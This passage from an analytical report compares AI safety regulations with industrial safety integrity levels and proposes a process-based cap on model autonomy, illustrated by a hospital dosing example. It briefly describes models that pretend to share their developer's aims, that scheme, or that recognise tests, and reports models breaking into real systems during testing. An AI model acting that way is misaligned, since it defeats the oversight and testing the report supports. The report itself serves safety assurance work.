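| SC rating | Yes | Yes, four levels | Yes, more independent at higher levels | Yes, in the safety manual | Yes, caps the SIL |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, covers the company's management | No, one set of controls | Yes | None for a particular model | None |
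| AI Act, Article 17 | Partly, a system with an intended purpose | No levels | Sometimes | Yes, in the instructions for use | A system that fails the assessment can't go on sale |
| EU code of practice | Partly, a model and four named risks | Some required methods, no levels | Usually, for tests of the model | Partly, the developer states when its reasoning would fail | Developer has to hold back a model if it judges the risk unacceptable |
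| SB 53 | No, covers a developer's frontier models | No | Not required | Developer publishes intended uses and restrictions | Only what the developer's framework contains |
| Company frameworks | Partly, a model and certain capabilities | Safeguards by level, chosen by the company | Varies | Varies | Yes, set and applied by the company |
| AI Assurance Levels | No, covers the company and its systems | Levels for audit methods, not development methods | Yes | Findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold | None on release |
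| Future of Life Institute index | No, covers the company | No | Yes, without inside access | None | None |

No scheme for AI has all five features. The most consistent gap is in the first column. A rating for a language model would have to apply to a function as specific as that of Reeve's temperature transmitter, such as refusing to help with a certain class of weapon when the model has certain tools. The four risks in the EU code are a start, but each covers a very wide range of requests and situations.

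None of the schemes requires stricter methods for stronger claims about a model. The EU code comes closest by requiring "state-of-the-art" tests, but this is a single standard that changes over time. A developer who has tested a model exhaustively and one who has only barely met the code's requirements can both report that the risk is acceptable.

### Negligence, records and the missing evidence

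Defenders of these schemes can reasonably argue that they catch a good deal of carelessness. A developer has to put someone in charge of risk, write down its limits, test for the dangers it has named, and avoid lying about the results. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework also breaks the law, whereas before it mainly risked embarrassment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter of the EU code as a minimum standard that may shape what the world expects of developers. These benefits do not require a known failure rate. For example, a regulator who finds that a company never ran the tests it promised has good reason to distrust its claims.

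The schemes also create records, which conventional software has badly lacked. Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten to report a death. It must also investigate the cause and keep the documents for at least five years. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will report each year on the critical incidents it has reviewed.

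Records like these could eventually show whether developers with better practices have fewer serious failures. But California's reports will be anonymous and will combine incidents from different companies, so outside researchers won't be able to match failures to practices. The state also defines most critical incidents by actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The three cases Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests, would probably not have counted. Short's study of railway signalling had the same weakness.

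European records may be incomplete too. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that developers had to report a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but may not have to report future incidents.

Critics object that a developer can satisfy much of this with little evidence about how its models behave. The objection is strongest against ISO/IEC 42001, since two companies with equally good procedures can both earn the certificate even if one company's model gives dangerous help far more often. It also applies to SB 53, because a developer can meet its duties with a weak framework as long as it follows that framework. The objection is weaker against the EU code, which requires test results, outside evaluators in most cases, and a reasoned case for each model.

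Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that even under the code, developers decide what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing. These choices affect the outcome, but developers do not have to disclose them as choices, and officials can't easily compare them between companies. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Martino Lena thinks access is necessary but not enough, and suggests a public list of these choices that every developer would have to fill in.

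A statement that a model's risk is acceptable means little without the rule the developer used to decide when to stop testing. If one developer stops after 300 tests without a failure and another after 30,000, the second has evidence for a failure rate 100 times lower, provided that the tests are realistic and the model doesn't distinguish them from real use. The AI Office already has the power to ask both developers for those numbers and to run its own tests.

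## How would a process-based cap on AI systems work?

No scheme in force limits what developers may claim for a model according to how carefully they built it. Such a cap would need rules on what the rating covers, what it limits, what evidence each level requires, who judges that evidence, and when a rating ends. Engineers have proposed some of these rules separately.

### Integrity levels for AI

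Setting a target for an AI system is relatively easy. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats the control system as a black box. The system's target SIL depends on the harm that faulty behaviour could cause, so the same method works for relays and neural networks. Different functions of one system can have different targets. On the Copenhagen Metro, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the interlocking is SIL 4 and vehicle door control is SIL 3.

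Specifying what a developer must do to meet the target is harder. The usual approach is to require stricter techniques for higher SILs. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) sees major limitations in applying this approach to AI.

IEC 61508 advises against AI at SIL 2 and above, which is already a crude cap. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads this advice as covering more than fault correction, and explains it on the grounds that AI may make it harder to show that software is correct, understandable, predictable and testable. But the advice applies equally to carefully and carelessly built networks, so a developer gains nothing by doing better work.

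*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert et al., 2023) proposed a finer scale, the "AI-SIL", which combines a function's ordinary SIL with the complexity of the AI's task. Complexity depends on how varied the inputs are and how far the same input can lead to different outputs. The AI-SIL determines which development and checking techniques the developer should use. A network that reads one pressure sensor might therefore need less work than one that interprets a busy street, even if both had the same SIL.

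The last step of that scheme needs a table of techniques for each level. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) doubt that anyone can write one. They think the AI techniques listed for a given SIL should be as effective as the conventional techniques listed for it, but the standards never state how effective those are. They also note that models for common classification tasks misclassify between one in ten and one in 1,000 inputs, even when developers follow many good practices. By comparison, SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands.

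Adler and Klaes prefer assurance cases, which can be tailored to a particular system. Each supplier writes a case for its own component and states its assumptions, and the manufacturer combines the cases. For example, an infrared camera can detect workers only if their body heat is visible through their clothes, so the factory may have to restrict what they wear, a requirement that no general table of techniques would contain.

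### Process evidence in cases for advanced models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, in their frameworks for advanced models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reviewed the research behind this idea and found that most researchers concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They compare this with aviation, where the case that an aircraft is safe to fly rests on engineering decisions made throughout its development, and only partly on its test flights.

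The proposed safety case would cover a model's whole life. Before training, for example, managers might ask whether better performance justifies a design whose written reasoning is harder to follow. In the sample case, the developer has to control two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. For the weapons hazard, the developer records that it cannot remove all the dangerous information from such a large training dataset. It then trains the model on human feedback, adds more safety training because the feedback is imperfect, and names someone to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

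This record would help an assessor find a step that the developer skipped, but it would be much less useful for estimating the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues cite, as an example of risk reduction, work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The lowest SIL requires at least a tenfold reduction in risk, and this reduction counts only if the model behaves the same way outside tests.

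They also disagree with an earlier paper by Hilton and colleagues, which they read as implying that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think culture matters more as models become more capable and harder to understand. The 737 MAX case supports this view, since some people inside Boeing knew about the problem.

### Building the cap

The cap described here is new but takes three rules from IEC 61508: the lowest limit applies, a rating holds only under stated conditions, and higher levels require a more independent assessor. The requirement for evidence from the whole of development comes from Feakins and colleagues. The levels, their contents and the decision to limit a model's autonomy are new, and nobody has tested them.

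The rating would cover one version of a model, with fixed instructions and tools, for one stated use. A narrow use makes the hazards easier to list and can remove some of them. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a medical advice system, which has no need to query its language model about how to make chemical weapons and should be unable to do so.

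What the rating limits would depend on whether anyone can measure the relevant failure rate. For a small component like the tank's learned trip, testers can measure it, and the rating could limit the SIL, as systematic capability does now. For the severe failures of a large model they can't, and a SIL based on the rating alone would use process evidence in place of a failure rate. In that case the rating should limit what the model may do without a person's approval, and which systems it may reach:

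permitted autonomy = lowest of (limit from process, limit from tests, limit from safeguards)

Suppose a hospital wants a model to help with prescriptions. Each level in the table also requires the evidence for the levels listed above it.

| Process level | Evidence that the assessor must find | Most that the model may do | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Produce drafts that a person checks in full | Summarise treatment guidelines |
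| 1 | A record of the exact version, instructions and tools; a list of hazards; every test result, including the failures | Recommend actions that a person approves one by one | Suggest a dose to a pharmacist |
| 2 | Records of training data and rewards; an independent repeat of some tests; evidence that safety training works in situations it did not cover | Act alone where conventional checks limit the harm | Adjust doses of drugs that a doctor has already prescribed |
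| 3 | Access to versions saved during training; training runs repeated with one step removed; tests of whether the model recognises tests | Act alone where conventional checks cover only some of the harm | Choose new drugs |

Level 3 would not be enough on its own to let the model choose drugs, because the process level only sets an upper limit on autonomy. The hospital would still need test results and safeguards good enough for that use, and if either fell short, the model would stay at a lower level of autonomy.

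Approval by a person is also weaker protection than it looks. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a well-known tendency for people who supervise automation to either ignore it or trust it completely. There may also be too little time to check. If the model suggests 10,000 doses a day and a pharmacist needs 30 seconds for each, checking them takes about 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. A hospital that assigns two pharmacists to the job doesn't really have a person deciding whether each dose is right.

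The assessor needs independence and access. Bloomfield and Rushby see a strong role for scrutiny inside the companies, because the people who work on a product know enough to anticipate its hazards. They acknowledge that this risks regulatory capture, as happened with Boeing, but think the system has otherwise worked well in aviation. Under the cap, the developer's staff could collect the evidence, while outsiders decide the level and repeat some of the tests. Outsiders should also decide how serious each hazard is, because Boeing's own hazard rating determined how much scrutiny its software received. AI Assurance Levels could describe how thoroughly the outsiders had checked.

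A rating would end when the developer changes the weights or the user changes the instructions or tools, unless the assessor agrees that the change can't affect the hazards in question. A serious incident would suspend the rating, and smaller warnings could lower it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "safety performance indicators", measurements that show when part of a safety argument is no longer true. For example, the argument might assume that a self-driving car stays at least a metre from pedestrians. If the car often comes closer, that assumption is wrong, even if the car has never hit anyone. The hospital would have to set its thresholds before the model goes into use, when nobody yet has a reason to explain the warnings away.

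### Giving the AI no credit

Bloomfield and Rushby use "credit" to mean how far a safety argument depends on the AI behaving well. At one end of the range, developers try to make the model itself trustworthy through training and testing. At the other, the model gets no credit, and the argument relies on conventional equipment that checks the model. They would put most of the effort into the second approach, because assuring critical equipment takes a detailed understanding of how it works, which nobody has for a large trained model. Engineers have long treated commercial software of uncertain origin the same way.

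An unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a block of airspace is a good candidate for the two-channel argument. An AI can fly it freely within the block, while a conventional navigation system tracks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over at the boundary. The aircraft will stay inside even if the AI is badly wrong. If this conventional guard is simple enough that it might be free of faults, the argument can support a very strong claim.

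A self-driving car is harder to guard, because the guard has to locate pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning too. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same perception software would have failed in the same way. Simple emergency braking avoids this dependence but protects against only some accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which the braking systems on current cars gave some protection against rear-end collisions and none against side collisions at junctions.

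They suggest arranging protection in layers, as nuclear plants do. A plant has an operating control system, a second system that steps in to keep the reactor within safe limits, and a shutdown system. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system, but the second system means a shutdown is seldom needed. In a car, a second AI with its own sensors could play the middle role. Its purpose would be to make emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable, and the safety claim would not rely on it to prevent accidents.

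*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an industrial design of this kind. The AI helps operators understand how leaking hydrogen is spreading. A separate emergency shutdown, built from conventional safety logic, doesn't depend on the AI or on the software that monitors it. But the AI and the shutdown can take the same input data, so one wrong sensor reading could cause errors in both.

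Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, draw a bold conclusion from such designs. If a proven safety function stands apart from the control system, they argue, an AI that misbehaves will mostly cause unnecessary shutdowns, which is a problem of reliability and not of safety. The AI could even keep learning in service, because nobody's safety depends on what it learns. Where no separate safety function exists, they would keep the old control program as a backup and have a monitor switch to it. The owner then has to show three things:

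- The monitor notices trouble and switches before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The old program can recover from the state in which it takes over.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old program fail.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby urge governments to regulate the deployed system and its use instead of concentrating on the model. They accept that a general-purpose language model is much harder to guard. Conventional tools can check some of its outputs, such as a schedule or a piece of code, regardless of how the model produced them, but they cannot check most open-ended work.

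A process cap is most useful for work of that kind. If a conventional guard can prevent the harm, the owner should build it first, because it gives better protection than any record of careful training. But the model's behaviour still matters even with a good guard, as the hospital's doses show.

### Ten thousand doses a day

Suppose that the hospital belongs to a large network whose model proposes 10,000 drug doses a day. One in 1,000 is above the safe limit for the patient. A conventional program looks up the limit and blocks any dose that exceeds it. An assessor has given this checker SC 3, and tests show that it misses one excessive dose in 10,000. The number of overdoses that get through is

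10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 excessive doses a day

10 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000 missed overdoses a day

1/1,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵ missed overdoses an hour

That is about one overdose every 1,000 days. SIL 1 requires a rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, so the network's protection against overdoses doesn't qualify for any SIL.

The standard's hourly column applies because the checker faces about 3,650 demands a year, far too many for the per-demand column, where one miss in 10,000 would be good enough for SIL 3. The checker's SC 3 doesn't help, and SC 4 wouldn't either, because the lowest limit decides and the calculated failure rate is already too high for SIL 1.

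What drives the result is how often the model gets the dose wrong. The checker is the same in every row of this table:

| Model's excessive doses | Demands on the checker | Missed overdoses | Rate per hour | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 a day | One in 100 days | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day | One in 1,000 days | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day | One in 27 years | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
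| 1 in 100,000 | One in 10 days | One in 270 years | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | One in 100 days | One in 2,700 years | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |

To reach SIL 1 with this checker, the model must exceed the limit less than once in about 4,200 proposals. Otherwise, the checker must miss fewer than one in about 42,000 excessive doses. Any imperfect safety function lets through a share of the unsafe outputs it receives, so more get through when a worse model produces more of them. Winther and Fredriksen's distinction between reliability and safety therefore works only while the AI seldom triggers the safety function.

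The SIL also depends on the number of doses. A single hospital with 1,000 doses a day could reach SIL 1 with the same model and checker, although the risk per dose would still be one in ten million. Whoever sets the target has to decide whether to count harm per hour across the network or per patient.

At least the model's error rate is easy to monitor, because the checker logs nearly every excessive dose. If the network expects ten a day and the errors occur independently, it should see 20 or more on only about one day in 290. Several such days in a month would be a good reason to lower the model's rating before anyone is hurt.

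The calculation also assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the model's. Suppose that a clerk enters a child's weight of 22 pounds as 22 kilograms. The model proposes more than twice the right dose, and the checker, which reads the same record, sets a limit that is also more than twice what it should be. If one in 1,000 of the excessive doses has a cause like this, an extra overdose gets through every 100 days, which is ten times the rate calculated before. Testing the checker on correct records would not find this problem.

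The checker also can't catch a wrong drug at a permitted dose, because it only compares the dose with the limit for the drug the model named. If the model names the wrong drug once in 100,000 proposals, the hospital will give a patient the wrong drug once every ten days, 100 times as often as the checker misses an overdose. Even a perfect checker wouldn't reduce the rate of wrong drugs. A second program could reject drugs that don't match the patient's diagnosis, but it couldn't choose between two that do, which is the kind of judgement the hospital wanted a model for.

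Under the cap, a model at process level 2 could therefore adjust doses through the checker if the hospital first fixes the overdose rate. However good the checker was, the model could not choose drugs without a pharmacist's approval.

### Objections to the cap

One objection is that numbered levels suggest a precision that nobody has, since nobody knows how many more failures the work for level 3 prevents than the work for level 2. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) warns that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday techniques do not scale up to provide it. A developer therefore can't earn a critical rating just by running ten times as many informal tests. This objection rules out using levels as a substitute for a measured failure rate. Levels can still serve as a veto, which only requires ranking developers' processes, though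 three levels are easier to defend than ten. For example, a developer with no record of its failed tests deserves less trust than one with a complete record.

Another worry is that safety cases can become mere paperwork. Feakins and colleagues call a safety case "paper safety" if it merely approves what a company has already decided. They report that Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, considers safety cases a bad influence on people's thinking and would rather have developers simply collect evidence. If a process level could raise a claim, a well-written but misleading file would make people less safe, so the objection defeats using the level as a substitute for measured failure rates. The objection is weaker against the veto, because a misleading file might let a developer escape the process limit, but the limits from tests and safeguards would remain. The veto would then have wasted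 money and effort without permitting anything new. Assessors can also reduce the problem by repeating tests they choose themselves instead of reading about the developer's tests.

The lack of an agreed list of techniques is more damaging. Adler and Klaes show why the conventional tables can't justify a list for AI, and Feakins and colleagues note that advanced AI lacks the industry standards from which other engineers derive their safety requirements. Without a list, nobody can justify substituting process assurance for measured failure rates. The lower levels of a veto don't need a list, because few people would dispute that a developer should know which version it tested and report the tests that went badly. Level 3 is much more doubtful, because its requirements are plausible but there is no evidence yet that models which meet them behave better. A regulator who adopted the cap today could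 enforce level 1, try out level 2, and treat level 3 as a research programme.

Smaller companies could fairly complain about the cost. For the most critical aircraft software, Bloomfield and Rushby report that assurance typically costs more than developing the system. A small firm that builds a product on someone else's model may also be unable to get the model's training records at any price. The modular cases that Adler and Klaes describe would help, because the model's developer could assemble its evidence once and supply it to every customer. The small firm would then have to justify only its own instructions, tools and checks. A developer that refused to share its evidence would hold all its customers at a low level and might lose sales as a result. A cap that only a few large firms could afford to satisfy would be bad policy, although these problems don't affect the logic of either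 the veto or the substitute.

The last danger is that people will mistake the cap for proof that a system achieves that level. A hospital might dismiss its pharmacists because its model has reached level 3. Anyone who uses the rating as a substitute for measured failure rates makes this mistake deliberately. The cap could still block a claim in principle, but in practice it could do harm if people who see a high level relax the other safeguards. A certificate should therefore state the lowest of the three limits and what sets it. For the hospital network, it would state that the protection against overdoses meets no SIL because the model proposes too many overdoses.
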